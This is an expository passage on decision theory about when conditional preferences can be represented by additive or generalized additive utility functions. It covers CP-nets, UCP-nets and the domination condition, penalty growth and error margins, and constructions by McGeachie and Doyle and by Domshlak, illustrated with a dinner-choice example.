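Preferences of this kind often still have a consistent utility. Brafman and colleagues prove that some ranking satisfies a TCP-net if its links form no cycle in any circumstance, once one adds arrows from the attributes that determine relative importance to the attributes they affect. These extra arrows are necessary. Suppose A is more important than B given c₁, and B is more important than A given c₂. Suppose also that c₂ is better given a₁, and c₁ is better given a₂. With a₁ better than a₂ and b₁ better than b₂,

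a₁b₂c₁ ≻ a₂b₁c₁ ≻ a₂b₁c₂ ≻ a₁b₂c₂ ≻ a₁b₂c₁,

so these preferences have no consistent utility, additive or otherwise.

### When an additive score exists

Preferences over a single attribute often don't depend on the other attributes. For example, Engel and Wellman (2008) note in *CUI Networks* that buyers usually prefer higher quality whatever the other attributes are. Independence of a group of attributes is a stricter condition, because the trade-offs within the group must stay the same when attributes outside it change. Engel and Wellman think people's preferences often meet this condition too.

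Even when utilities are not a sum of separate attribute scores, such a sum can sometimes produce the same ranking. In an example that Engel and Wellman take from Bacchus and Grove, being healthy and wealthy has utility 5, healthy but poor 2, wealthy but sick 1, and poor and sick 0. These utilities are not a sum, because health adds 4 for a wealthy person and 2 for a poor one. But scoring health as 2 and wealth as 1 gives totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which rank the four outcomes in the same order. The original utilities also contain information about choices between gambles, which the ranking does not include.

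Debreu proved the best-known positive result in 1960, in a paper later reprinted as *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013). Engel and Wellman credit the general principle, that independence of every group yields an additive score, to Debreu, Peter Fishburn and W. M. Gorman, whose paper appeared in 1968. The theorem assumes that:

- the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous;
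- the possible values of each attribute form a connected set, such as all the prices in an interval;
- every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest;
- at least three attributes are essential, meaning that changing them sometimes makes a difference to the person.

An additive score then represents the preferences exactly. It is nearly unique, because the only changes allowed are multiplying all the attribute scores by the same positive number and adding a constant to each. Differences between scores are therefore meaningful, even though the theorem starts with only a ranking.

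With only two essential attributes, independence of every group says no more than independence of each attribute, which doesn't constrain trade-offs enough. Suppose two attributes x and y range from 0 to 2 and someone's utility is

u(x, y) = x + y + 0.1xy(x − y).

More of either attribute is always better. The outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, and so are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). An additive score that matches these ties must give every step from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2 the same value on both attributes, so it must also score (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally. But their utilities are 3.2 and 2.8, so no additive score represents these preferences.

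The hexagon condition rules out such cases by requiring the last tie to hold whenever the earlier ones do. Root and Sadler (2026) describe it in *A Theory of Network Games Part I* as the weakest extra condition they know of for two attributes. With three essential attributes, it follows from independence.

Many real choices mix continuous attributes such as price with yes-or-no attributes such as parking. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that only some attributes need to be solvable for an additive score to exist, however few values the others have. Roughly, an attribute is solvable if one can adjust it finely enough to offset changes in the others. Independence guarantees an additive score if at least three attributes are solvable. Two are enough if the preferences also satisfy the Thomsen condition, a close relative of the hexagon condition.

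### Five yes-or-no attributes

If every attribute has only a few values, independence of every group does not guarantee that an additive score fits the ranking. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg discovered this in 1959 while studying probability. Bruno de Finetti had proposed conditions for ranking events by probability, but it was an open question whether every ranking that met them could be matched by an assignment of probabilities. An event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the states in it, just as an additive score for yes-or-no attributes is the sum of the points for the attributes present. De Finetti's main condition, that adding the same states to two events never changes their order, corresponds to independence of every group.

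The following example fails in the same way as theirs. Give five desirable features these points:

| Feature | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 390 | 90 | 200 | 291 | 600 |

Ranking all 32 combinations by their totals puts ce, with 800 points, directly above abd, with 771. Swapping these two puts abd directly above ce and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.

The new ranking is still complete and transitive, because the two combinations were neighbours. Every group of features is still independent of the rest. Independence links pairs of combinations that differ in the same way but share different features, and abd and ce differ in all five features, so no other pair is linked to theirs. Yet the ranking now includes these four preferences:

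- a ≻ bd (390 against 381 points);
- cd ≻ ab (491 against 480);
- be ≻ ad (690 against 681);
- abd ≻ ce (the swapped pair).

For an additive score to fit, the four totals on the left would have to add up to more than the four on the right. But on each side, a, b and d appear twice and c and e appear once, so the two sums are equal and no additive score fits.

The original points reverse only one of the 496 pairs. Another set of points, with 9 for a, 2 for b, 4 for c, 7 for d and 14 for e, reverses none but ties nine pairs that the ranking orders strictly. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) calls a ranking almost representable if some additive score reverses none of its pairs, even if it ties some. The same paper reports that the problem can't arise with fewer than five yes-or-no attributes.

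*Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) recounts that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing condition, which Dana Scott put into a simpler algebraic form in 1964. Under Scott's cancellation condition, if every attribute value appears equally often on the left and right sides of a list of preferences o₁ ⪰ o₁′, …, oₖ ⪰ oₖ′, then none of those preferences may be strict. A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes has an exact additive representation if and only if it meets this condition for lists of every length.

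The condition is necessary because the two sides of such a list always have equal total scores. It is sufficient because finding an additive score means solving a finite set of linear inequalities, with one unknown for each attribute value. If these inequalities have no solution, then by a standard theorem of linear algebra some of them, possibly repeated, add up to a contradiction, which gives a list that violates the condition.

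The wine preferences and the traveller's preferences about journeys and airlines both violate the condition with a list of two. The shortest list that shows a violation in the five-feature ranking has four entries, the minimum possible when independence holds for yes-or-no attributes. A program can test a particular ranking without lists by solving the inequalities directly. For the 32 combinations, it only has to compare neighbours in the ranking, which gives 31 inequalities in five unknowns.

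*Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) replaces the endless series of conditions with a test for cycles in a larger set of combinations, which may contain several copies of a feature. In this set, if a ≻ bd, then a together with any other features ranks above bd together with the same features. In the example, we can start with all the features on the left of the four preferences and replace one left-hand side at a time with its right-hand side. Each replacement makes the collection worse, but the fourth returns it to the original features.

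### Joining additive scores from different circumstances

If a single circumstance causes all the flips, one might use a separate additive score for each value of that circumstance. The diner could have one score for fish-soup dinners and another for vegetable-soup dinners. But it is difficult to put these scores on one scale so that they also correctly rank outcomes with different circumstances.

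Root and Sadler solve this problem for network games, in which a player's payoff depends on her own action and on the actions of others connected to her. A student's satisfaction might depend on how much she studies and how much each of her friends does. Her own action s₀ plays the part of the circumstance, and the utility has the form

u(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ) = g₁(s₀, s₁) + … + gₙ(s₀, sₙ).

When her own action s₀ is fixed, this is an ordinary additive score over her friends' actions. Each term can change with s₀, so her own action can reverse her preference about a friend's action, but one friend's action cannot reverse her preference about another's.

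Their theorem applies to complete, transitive and continuous preferences over connected sets of actions. It also requires that she have a reference action that meets two conditions. At least two friends' actions must matter when she takes it, and every outcome must be exactly as good as some outcome in which she takes it. Under these assumptions, a utility of this form exists if and only if the preferences satisfy joint independence, a cancellation condition on certain lists of four comparisons in which her own action and her friends' actions can change together. The utility is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

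The proof first uses the older theorem to find an additive score for each fixed s₀. It then takes two outcomes with a given action, pairs each with an equally good outcome with the reference action, and rescales the scores so that both outcomes in one pair score 0 and both in the other score 1. Joint independence makes the scores agree halfway between 0 and 1, then at the quarters, and so on, and continuity extends the agreement to the remaining points between 0 and 1. A further argument extends it beyond that range.

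Having an additive score for each action is not sufficient. With suitable constants, one of Root and Sadler's examples has two friends and the utility

u = 0.15s₀ − s₀² + s₀ ln(s₁ + s₂).

For any fixed positive s₀, the player prefers a higher s₁ + s₂, so s₁ + s₂ is an additive score. But the utility also implies the four preferences below, where each outcome lists her own action first.

| Better outcome | Utility | Worse outcome | Utility |
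|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.5, 1) | −0.773 | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | −0.850 |
| (1, 2, 0.5) | 0.066 | (1.2, 2, 1) | 0.058 |
| (1, 0.5, 2) | 0.066 | (1.2, 0.5, 2.5) | 0.058 |
| (1.2, 2, 2.5) | 0.545 | (1, 2, 2) | 0.536 |

Each combination of her own action with one friend's action appears equally often among the better and the worse outcomes. A joined score would therefore give both groups the same total. The better outcomes must have the higher total, so no joined score fits.

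A joined additive score also fails when one action always beats another, however much the friends do, and more from the friends is always better, without limit. Its numbers must rise in proportion to the friends' total, so the worse action's score would have to rise without limit while staying below every score for the better action. An ordinary utility can avoid this problem by keeping the worse action's numbers below a ceiling even as they rise.

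A weaker requirement is that the score correctly rank only the player's own actions, for each fixed choice by her friends. Root and Sadler prove that, for finitely many actions, such a score exists exactly when a cancellation condition like Scott's holds for lists of every length. They also show that no fixed list length suffices for all games.

The logarithmic example does have a score that meets this weaker requirement:

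v = −e^(s₀) − e^(0.15 − s₀)(s₁ + s₂).

For any fixed actions by her friends, v ranks the player's own actions exactly as u does, so a program using v would always choose the right action for her. But v falls when her friends do more, while u rises. If the program also had to choose her group of friends, it would pick the least active one, which she likes least.

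## How large must the numbers be before conditional scores stop reversing the ranking?

An additive score fails for the soup-and-wine dinner because it gives each wine one number for all soups. The obvious repair is to let the wine's number depend on the soup:

u(soup, wine) = s(soup) + m(soup, wine).

This is a generalized additive utility, or GAI utility, which is a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of attributes. The groups may overlap, as {soup} and {soup, wine} do here. The term m can give a higher score to white with fish soup and to red with vegetable soup, so the earlier contradiction disappears. But the sum can still rank dinners wrongly if the numbers in m are too large compared with those in s.

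### Sums of overlapping terms

Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, explain when a utility splits into a sum of overlapping terms. Their utilities rank gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes, by their probability-weighted average utility. Suppose the attributes fall into three groups, X, Y and Z. The utility has the form f(X, Z) + g(Y, Z) if and only if, for any fixed values of Z, the person cares only how likely each X-value and each Y-value is, not whether they tend to occur together.

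In the earlier health-and-wealth example, with utilities of 5, 2, 1 and 0, the person cares whether health and wealth occur together. If all four combinations are equally likely, her expected utility is 2. If a coin toss gives her either both or neither, it is 2.5, although her chances of health and of wealth are still one half each. Her utility therefore needs a term for health and wealth together.

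Fewer numbers are needed when the groups of attributes are small. If ten two-valued attributes are arranged in a line and each interacts only with its neighbours, nine tables of four numbers (36 in total) replace 1,024 separate utilities.

A sum of terms for pairs of attributes cannot represent every utility function. Engel and Wellman give an example with health, wealth and location. For someone at top fitness, living in the city instead of the country adds 2 to utility if she is rich and subtracts 1 if she is poor, a difference of 3. The difference is 1.5 if she is in good health and 0 if she is sick. A sum of terms for pairs would make these three differences equal, so these utilities need a table for all three attributes together.

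### Putting numbers into a CP-net

A UCP-net is a CP-net whose tables contain numbers. An attribute's table assigns a number to each of the attribute's values for every combination of its parents' values, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of one entry from each table. In *UCP-Networks*, Boutilier and colleagues also require the resulting ranking to obey the CP-net. This requirement matters because the sums can rank outcomes in the wrong order even when every row of every table is in the right order.

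Suppose a program gives the diner's fish soup 1 point and vegetable soup 0, and gives a wine 3 points if it suits the soup and 0 otherwise. Taken separately, the soup scores and the wine scores agree with her stated preferences. But the totals rank vegetable-red (3 points) above fish-red (1 point), and her preferences imply the opposite order. The table lists the dinners in the order her preferences imply and shows what happens as the points for fish soup increase.

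| Dinner | Fish soup 1 | Fish soup 3 | Fish soup 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish-white | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Fish-red | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Vegetable-red | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vegetable-white | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fish-red gets points only for the soup, and vegetable-red only for the match between soup and wine. The score therefore puts them in the right order if and only if fish soup earns more points than a suitable wine. If fish soup earns 3 points, the two dinners tie, and at any higher number the score is consistent.

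### The domination condition

The same reasoning works for any attribute X in an acyclic net. Suppose X changes from x₂ to a better value x₁ while everything else stays the same. The only table entries that can change are those of X and its children, because no other table mentions X. Let f be the table of X and p the values of its parents. For each child i, let gᵢ be its table, yᵢ its value and qᵢ the values of its other parents. The total does not fall if

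f(x₁, p) − f(x₂, p) ≥ Σᵢ [gᵢ(yᵢ, x₂, qᵢ) − gᵢ(yᵢ, x₁, qᵢ)].

The left side is the gain in X's own table from the change, and the right side is the resulting loss in its children's tables. The domination condition requires this inequality to hold for every pair of values with x₁ ranked above x₂ and for every combination of the other values. Boutilier and colleagues present this condition as necessary and sufficient for a set of numerical tables to be a UCP-net.

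Checking the condition involves only X, its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Suppose every attribute has two values, and X has no parents and two children, each with one other parent. Then there are 16 combinations to check, however many attributes the whole net has. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of this neighbourhood, so an attribute with many children can still take a long time to check.

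For strict preferences, the condition must use > instead of ≥. If fish soup gets 3 points, the dinner satisfies the ≥ condition, since 3 ≥ 3, yet fish-red and vegetable-red tie. The tie also violates preferential independence, because vegetable soup is at least as good as fish soup with red wine but not with white, so the ranking of the soups depends on the wine. With a strict inequality, every worsening flip lowers the total, so the score is consistent.

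The condition also lets a program find the best outcome quickly by going through the net from parents to children, giving each attribute its best value for the parent values already chosen. If the restaurant has only red wine, this procedure picks fish soup. That is correct when fish soup has 4 points, but when it has 1 point, the highest-scoring dinner available is vegetable soup with red wine. In a general GAI utility, finding the maximum can take much longer because the best value of one attribute may depend on choices the program has not yet made.

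### A quicker test, and what it misses

Boutilier and colleagues offer a simpler test that avoids going through all the combinations. For each attribute, find Minspan, the smallest difference between two values in any row of its table, and Maxspan, the largest such difference. The test accepts the net if, for every attribute X,

Minspan(X) ≥ the sum of Maxspan over the children of X.

In the dinner example with fish soup at 4 points, the soup's Minspan is 4 and the wine's Maxspan is 3, so the net passes the test. Strict preferences again require a strict inequality.

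The test also needs all rows of a child's table to have the same lowest number, an assumption missing from the published statement. Suppose fish soup still has 4 points and vegetable soup 0, but the wines get 13 and 10 points with vegetable soup instead of 3 and 0. The net still passes because the differences within each row haven't changed. But vegetable soup now scores higher than fish soup with either wine, even though the diner prefers fish soup. Maxspan misses this because it compares entries within a row, while changing the soup moves the wine to a different row. These tables fail the full domination condition, which compares entries across rows.

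Even with this assumption, the quick test can require larger numbers than necessary. *Expressivity of Possibilistic Preference Networks with Constraints* (Ben Amor, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the choice of a holiday home. The holidaymaker prefers a flat to a house. She wants a flat to be small and downtown, and a house to be big and on the outskirts. Suppose the wrong size and the wrong place each lose 1 point for a flat and 5 points for a house. The quick test adds the largest penalties and requires the preference for a flat to be worth more than 10 points.

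The full condition requires only that the penalty for being a house be more than 2. In the hardest case, a flat and a house have the same size and location, which are both wrong for a flat but right for a house. The flat then loses 2 points, and the house loses only the points for being a house. The penalties of 5 apply only to houses, the type she likes less, so they cannot make a house score higher than a flat.

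Ben Amor and colleagues use products instead of sums, multiplying an outcome's degree of satisfaction by a weight below 1 for each bad choice. Their version of the quick test requires a parent's weight to be smaller than the product of its children's weights. Taking logarithms turns this condition into the rule for sums, with a strict inequality.

### How fast the numbers grow

In a long net, the numbers grow because each attribute's number has to outweigh its children's numbers. Suppose each two-valued attribute has a whole-number penalty for taking the value its table ranks lower, and a child's preferred value reverses whenever any one of its parents changes. An attribute's penalty must then be greater than the sum of its children's penalties, because changing the attribute to its lower-ranked value can make every child's current value the preferred one, which removes all of their penalties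 at once.

The last attribute can have a penalty of 1. Each earlier attribute needs a penalty at least 1 more than the sum of its children's penalties. If every attribute is a parent of all later ones, the minimum penalties, starting from the last attribute, are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With 20 attributes, the largest is 2¹⁹, or 524,288.

How much the penalties grow depends on the pattern of arrows:

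| Arrows among 20 attributes | Rows in all tables | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| From each attribute to the next | 39 | 20 |
| From each attribute to the next two | 75 | 17,710 |
| From each attribute to all later ones | 1,048,575 | 524,288 |

The last case is mainly of theoretical interest because nobody would fill in a million rows, but a patient person could fill in 75. In general, the smallest penalty for an attribute is the number of different paths that start from it and follow the arrows, including the path with no arrows. In a tree, where each attribute has at most one parent, this number never exceeds the number of attributes. It grows quickly when many paths rejoin.

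The doubling would be needed even if the utility did not add up penalties. Let 0 mark an attribute with its preferred value and 1 mark any other, with the first attribute on the left. When every attribute affects all later ones, one worsening flip changes 0111 into 1000, the same step as counting from seven to eight in binary. Such flips form a single chain through all 1,048,576 outcomes of the 20-attribute net, just as one chain ran through the four dinners. Any consistent whole-number utility must therefore cover a range of at least 1,048,575.

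Computers usually store numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format, which can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³. That is enough for 53 attributes in the worst case. With 54, the program has to round some of the totals, so some outcomes get the same number even though the diner prefers one to the other. The 32-bit format is enough for only 24 attributes in the worst case.

Large numbers near the top of the net may also let a program compare actions without going through every table. Boutilier and colleagues suggest working down from the top and stopping once one action's lead is too large for the remaining tables to reverse. This may happen early because the upper tables usually have the largest numbers.

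### How much error the numbers can tolerate

People's estimates of their own utilities are rough, so a score needs a safety margin. An attribute's slack is the smallest amount by which its gain exceeds the loss to its children, over all the cases in the domination condition. Suppose every table entry may be wrong by at most e, and the attribute has k children.

Changing the attribute replaces one entry in its own table and at most one in each child's table. The difference between the two totals therefore involves at most 2(1 + k) entries, an old one and a new one for each table. In the worst case all the errors push in the same direction, so the difference is wrong by at most 2(1 + k)e. No reversal can occur if, for every attribute,

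slack > 2(1 + k)e.

If fish soup scores 4 points and a matching wine scores 3, the soup has a slack of 1 and one child, so the ranking cannot reverse if the error e is below 0.25. At 0.25, the worst case lowers fish-red from 4 to 3.5 and raises vegetable-red from 3 to 3.5, so they tie, and any larger error can reverse their order.

Multiplying all the numbers by ten also multiplies the slack by ten. This helps if the errors come from rounding to whole points, because rounding errors stay the same size, but not if the diner misjudges each number by a certain percentage, because those errors grow with the numbers.

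The doubling penalties leave very little room for error, because each one, however large, exceeds the sum of the later ones by only 1. With 20 attributes, the first has 19 children, so the bound on e is 1/40. That is less than one part in 20 million of the first attribute's penalty of 524,288, and nobody could judge a penalty that precisely.

Penalties that triple at each step (1, 3, 9, 27 and so on) are much safer, because each is more than twice the sum of all the smaller ones. A larger penalty still outweighs all the smaller ones combined even if it is a third too low and each of them is a third too high. But with 20 attributes, the largest penalty is 1,162,261,467.

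### Did the diner say that soup matters more?

One objection is that the diner never said soup was more important than matching the wine. The program had to give soup more points because of the direction of an arrow. Ben Amor and colleagues remark that CP-nets prioritize parent variables even though nobody deliberately asked for this. Engel and Wellman think the domination condition somewhat limits where UCP-nets apply.

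Ben Amor and colleagues describe someone with reasonable preferences that no acyclic CP-net can represent. She likes a vacation in good weather best, then no vacation in bad weather, then a vacation in bad weather, and least of all no vacation in good weather. Whether she wants a vacation depends on the weather, and which weather she prefers depends on whether she has a vacation. Her ranking has the same pattern as the dinner scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in the column where fish soup has 1 point, so those scores would be right for her, although they were wrong for the diner.

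Boutilier and colleagues give a similar example with numbers. Two attributes have values a or ā and b or b̄, and the utilities are

u(ab) = 9, u(ab̄) = 1, u(āb) = 2, u(āb̄) = 8.

The preference between b and b̄ depends on the first attribute, and the preference between a and ā depends on the second, so no UCP-net on these two attributes represents the utility.

They propose merging the two attributes, as for cyclic CP-nets, into one with four values that score 9, 8, 2 and 1. Merging enough attributes can represent any utility, but the tables stay manageable only if the merged groups are small. They add that allowing cycles would also cover more utilities, but not all.

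Another possibility is to keep the arrow without giving the parent priority. In the networks that Ben Amor and colleagues propose, the rule that a parent's penalty must outweigh those of its children is optional. Applying the rule makes the network reproduce every strict preference in the corresponding CP-net, while dropping it allows the person to care more about the match than about the vacation. A program can therefore ask the user about importance separately.

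Engel and Wellman avoid the domination condition with their CUI networks, which rely on conditional utility independence. In their example about health, wealth and location, the utilities of wealth in the country are a rescaled version of those in the city at any fixed level of health. At top fitness, the city utilities for rich, middling and poor are 12, 6 and 3. Multiplying by two-thirds and adding 2 gives the country utilities of 10, 6 and 4. The person in the example prefers the city if she is rich and the country if she is poor, but her attitude to gambles over wealth is the same in both places. No sum of pairwise terms fits these utilities. A CUI network can still use the regularity in them, but its formula has to multiply terms as well as add them.

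The objection is a sound criticism of drawing the arrow carelessly, but it doesn't show that the domination condition is too strict. A preference for fish soup all else being equal also applies with red wine, so a program can check the arrow by asking which soup she would choose with red wine. If she says vegetable, raising the points for fish soup would make the score worse.

The priority is also limited, because an attribute must outweigh all its children together but need not outweigh its children and grandchildren together. In the three-attribute dinner, penalties of 5, 4 and 3 for the main course, soup and wine are consistent, even though the wrong soup and wine together carry a larger penalty than the wrong main course. Penalties of 4, 2 and 1, which make the wrong main course worse than the other two combined, are also consistent.

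### The value of one attribute given another

UCP-nets take their arrows from preferences. Brafman and Engel (2010), in *Decomposed Utility Functions and Graphical Models for Reasoning about Preferences*, start from probability theory instead. They define the conditional value of x given y as the amount that x adds once y is already present:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

This requires a utility for y alone, although outcomes normally specify every attribute. Setting the missing attributes to fixed reference values provides one. If the reference dinner is vegetable soup and red wine, subtracting 3 from each of the consistent totals gives it a score of 0. Fish-white then scores 4, fish-red 1 and vegetable-white −3. White wine given fish soup is worth 4 − 1 = 3, while white wine alone is worth −3. The sign changes because she prefers white wine with fish soup but red wine with vegetable soup.

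The definition gives a chain rule, u(x, y) = u(y) + u(x | y), which adds utilities where the probability chain rule multiplies probabilities. Brafman and Engel show that the resulting independence has the same basic properties as probabilistic independence, so algorithms written for probabilities can also work with utilities.

One of these properties is symmetry. If the value of wine doesn't depend on soup, the value of soup doesn't depend on wine. Preferential independence isn't symmetric, because the diner ranks the soups the same way with either wine, but her ranking of the wines changes with the soup. Fish soup adds 1 point with red wine and 7 with white, so its value depends on the wine even though it is always positive. Conditional values can therefore describe how two attributes interact without treating either as more important.

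### When the arrows stand for causes

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, uses this definition with graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the paper's example, a doctor is considering giving a patient an antibiotic. The drug affects the patient's symptoms and may cause an adverse reaction, which a certain risk factor makes more likely. The risk factor matters to the decision, but once the doctor takes as given whether the symptoms improve and whether the reaction occurs, it makes no further difference to the value of giving the drug.

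The causal Markov condition for value generalizes this. Given the values of an attribute's causal children, its conditional value does not depend on any other attributes except possibly its causes. In a CP-net, an attribute's preferences are independent of the rest given its parents, so the roles of parents and children are swapped. The utility of all the attributes together becomes

u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σᵢ u(Xᵢ | children of Xᵢ),

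which is a GAI utility whose groups come from the causal graph. With two-valued attributes, a term with c children needs at most 2^(c+1) numbers.

The condition assumes that the graph includes every shared effect of any two of its attributes. If the doctor left out the adverse reaction, the risk factor would still affect the value of the drug, but the graph would not show why. Correcting such an omission requires revising only the terms for the added effect and its direct causes. If the doctor learns that the risk factor does not cause the reaction, the condition implies that the risk factor should no longer affect the value of giving the drug.

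Vassend therefore makes a stronger claim than researchers on CP-nets, who try to record whatever preferences a person has. Under the causal condition, a person's beliefs about causes determine which dependencies her preferences should have. The main argument for the condition assumes that the value of an intervention depends only on its effects, so other things matter only as far as they influence those effects. Vassend thinks the condition can also suit people who judge acts by their motives, since a motive is a cause of the act and the condition allows causes to matter. The condition doesn't cover dependencies that aren't causal, such as the way the badness of a lie depends on whether utilitarianism is true.

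In a causal graph of the dinner, soup and wine both affect whether the flavours match, but soup doesn't cause wine. Adding the match as a third attribute turns the diner's utility into a sum of points for soup and points for the match. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that additive scores fail, because that proof held the other attributes fixed while the wine changed, and the match can't stay fixed when only the wine changes. The graph shows why the wine's value depends on the soup, but it doesn't determine how many points the soup or the match should get. If a match gets 3 points, the graph is equally consistent with fish soup getting 1 point or 4, but of the two, only 4 gives the diner's ranking.

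## How can a utility function be built that never contradicts the stated preferences?

Numbering the outcomes from worst to best gives a consistent utility function, but it is impractical when there are many attributes. Other constructions need less work or accept preference statements that a CP-net can't represent.

The three-attribute dinner is a convenient test for them. Its rules favour meat over fish as the main course, fish soup with meat, vegetable soup with fish, and a wine that suits the soup. These rules leave only one pair of dinners unranked: meat with vegetable soup and white wine, and fish with vegetable soup and red wine.

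### Counting the outcomes below

McGeachie and Doyle start from ceteris paribus statements about yes-or-no features. A program rewrites each statement as a pair of patterns, where 1 means that a feature is present, 0 that it is absent, and ∗ that it may be either, provided it is the same on both sides. If the features of a hotel are a pool, breakfast and parking, in that order, "I would rather have parking than breakfast" becomes

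∗01 ≻ ∗10.

This covers two comparisons, one between hotels with a pool and one between hotels without one. It also expresses a tradeoff between two features, which no row of a CP-net can do.

Each comparison becomes an arrow from the better outcome to the worse one. If the arrows form no cycle, any of four numbers gives a consistent utility:

- the number of outcomes that can be reached by following arrows down from the outcome;
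- the length of the longest path down from it;
- the length of the longest path in the whole graph, minus the longest path that arrives at the outcome;
- the outcome's position, counted from the bottom, in a list that respects every arrow.

If o is better than o′, the count used as the first number is at least 1 higher for o. Everything reachable from o′ is also reachable from o, and so is o′ itself, which is not reachable from o′ because there are no cycles.

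For the eight dinners, from best to worst, counting gives 7, 6 and 5, then 3 for both of the unranked dinners, then 2, 1 and 0. The longest path down gives 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The fourth method never produces a tie, because a list has to put one of the unranked dinners ahead of the other.

The choice of method matters more for outcomes that no statement mentions. McGeachie and Doyle give an example with seven outcomes in which m₁ is better than m₂, m₃ is better than m₄, and m₄ is better than both m₅ and m₆. Nothing is known about m₇. The first two methods give it 0, the lowest number, because nothing lies below it. The third gives it 2, the highest, because nothing lies above it. An online shop would put a product with unfamiliar features at the bottom of the page if it used the first method and at the top if it used the third.

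All four methods can take exponential time. With four features, the rules ∗∗∗1 ≻ ∗∗∗0, ∗∗10 ≻ ∗∗01, ∗100 ≻ ∗011 and 1000 ≻ 0111 arrange the 16 outcomes in a single binary-counting chain like the earlier one, and twenty such rules give a chain of more than a million outcomes. A program could store some of the values in advance to shorten later searches, but it would have to store more than 50,000 of them to keep each search to about 20 steps. Reading each outcome as a binary number gives a consistent utility immediately, so the example doesn't prove that the problem itself is hard. McGeachie and Doyle leave open how hard it is.

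### Splitting the features into groups

A companion paper by McGeachie and Doyle (2002), *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, replaces the one large graph with several small ones. The program starts with every feature in a group of its own. It merges two groups whenever a pair of rules shows that a preference within one group changes with a value in the other. It then draws a graph for each group, scores the group by the longest path down, and adds the results with a positive weight tᵢ for each group:

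u(o) = t₁u₁(o) + t₂u₂(o) + … + t_Q u_Q(o).

Rules that are consistent as a whole can still conflict within one group. Suppose a traveller makes three statements about hotels. Each one implies something about the features it mentions, taken one at a time:

| Statement | Pool | Breakfast | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pool is better than no pool | yes ≻ no | | |
| Rather breakfast than a pool | no ≻ yes | yes ≻ no | |
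| Rather parking than breakfast | | no ≻ yes | yes ≻ no |

The pool column and the breakfast column each contain a contradiction, so the program has to ignore one statement in each. It can't ignore the same statement in every column, because the total would then contradict that statement. McGeachie and Doyle turn these requirements into a logical formula and give it to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a way to make the formula true.

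There is only one solution here. The first statement appears only in the pool column, so it must win there. The second must then win in the breakfast column and the third in the parking column. Each feature therefore earns points when present. The second statement requires breakfast to be worth more than a pool, and the third requires parking to be worth more than breakfast. Weights of 1 for a pool, 2 for breakfast and 3 for parking satisfy both.

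If the traveller leaves out the first statement because it seems too obvious, nothing in the pool column contradicts "no ≻ yes". The program can then give a hotel a point for not having a pool. This score is consistent with the two statements she made, but it would surprise her.

The earlier ranking of five desirable features shows that independent groups do not always have an additive utility, although McGeachie and Doyle cite it as a basic result that they do. The method allows for such cases. The program finds the weights by solving linear inequalities, and if these have no solution, it can merge some groups and try again, or go back to the single large graph.

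If the N features are in groups of about log N features each and there are not too many conflicts, the whole procedure takes polynomial time. In the worst case, the number of conflicts could reach the factorial of the number of rules, which is more than 3.6 million for ten rules.

Conditional preferences make the groups large. The diner's preference for soup depends on the main course, so the program merges those two attributes. Her preference for wine depends on the soup, so wine joins the same group. A chain of twenty attributes would also become a single group, and the method would save nothing.

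### One weight per attribute

Merging loses the fact that the diner's preference for wine depends on the soup but not directly on the main course. A sum of overlapping tables can use this fact, with one table for the main course, one for the main course and soup, and one for the soup and wine. In *Graphically structured value-function compilation*, Brafman and Domshlak (2008) prove that for a certain class of simple qualitative statements about attributes with discrete values, there is always a compact utility of this kind that is consistent with the statements and keeps their independence structure.

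For acyclic CP-nets, Domshlak and colleagues give a quick way to fill in the tables. They use soft constraints, which attach a penalty to each combination of values of a few attributes instead of forbidding some combinations. An attribute is given 0 if it has the best value in the relevant row of its table, 1 if it has the second best, and so on. Its penalty is this number multiplied by a weight for that attribute. The outcome with the lowest total penalty is best.

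The program sets the weights from the bottom of the net upwards. An attribute with no children gets a weight of 1. Any other attribute X gets

w(X) = the sum, over the children Y of X, of w(Y) × (number of values of Y).

A worsening flip of X adds at least w(X) to the total. It can also move each child Y to a better position in its row, at most from last to first, which subtracts at most w(Y) × (number of values of Y − 1). The weight of X is greater than the sum of these maximum reductions, so the domination condition holds strictly and every worsening flip raises the total.

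In the three-attribute dinner, wine has no children and gets a weight of 1. Soup gets 1 × 2 = 2, and the main course gets 2 × 2 = 4. The eight dinners have these penalties:

| Main course | Soup | Wine | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meat | fish | white | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| meat | fish | red | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 |
| meat | vegetable | red | 0 + 2 + 0 | 2 |
| meat | vegetable | white | 0 + 2 + 1 | 3 |
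| fish | vegetable | red | 4 + 0 + 0 | 4 |
| fish | vegetable | white | 4 + 0 + 1 | 5 |
| fish | fish | white | 4 + 2 + 0 | 6 |
| fish | fish | red | 4 + 2 + 1 | 7 |

There are twelve worsening flips, four for each attribute, and the total has to rise at every one:

| Worsening flip | What stays fixed | Total before and after |
|---|---|---|
| white to red | meat, fish soup | 0 → 1 |
| red to white | meat, vegetable soup | 2 → 3 |
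| red to white | fish, vegetable soup | 4 → 5 |
| white to red | fish, fish soup | 6 → 7 |
| fish to vegetable soup | meat, white wine | 0 → 3 |
| fish to vegetable soup | meat, red wine | 1 → 2 |
| vegetable to fish soup | fish, white wine | 5 → 6 |
| vegetable to fish soup | fish, red wine | 4 → 7 |
| meat to fish | fish soup, white wine | 0 → 6 |
| meat to fish | fish soup, red wine | 1 → 7 |
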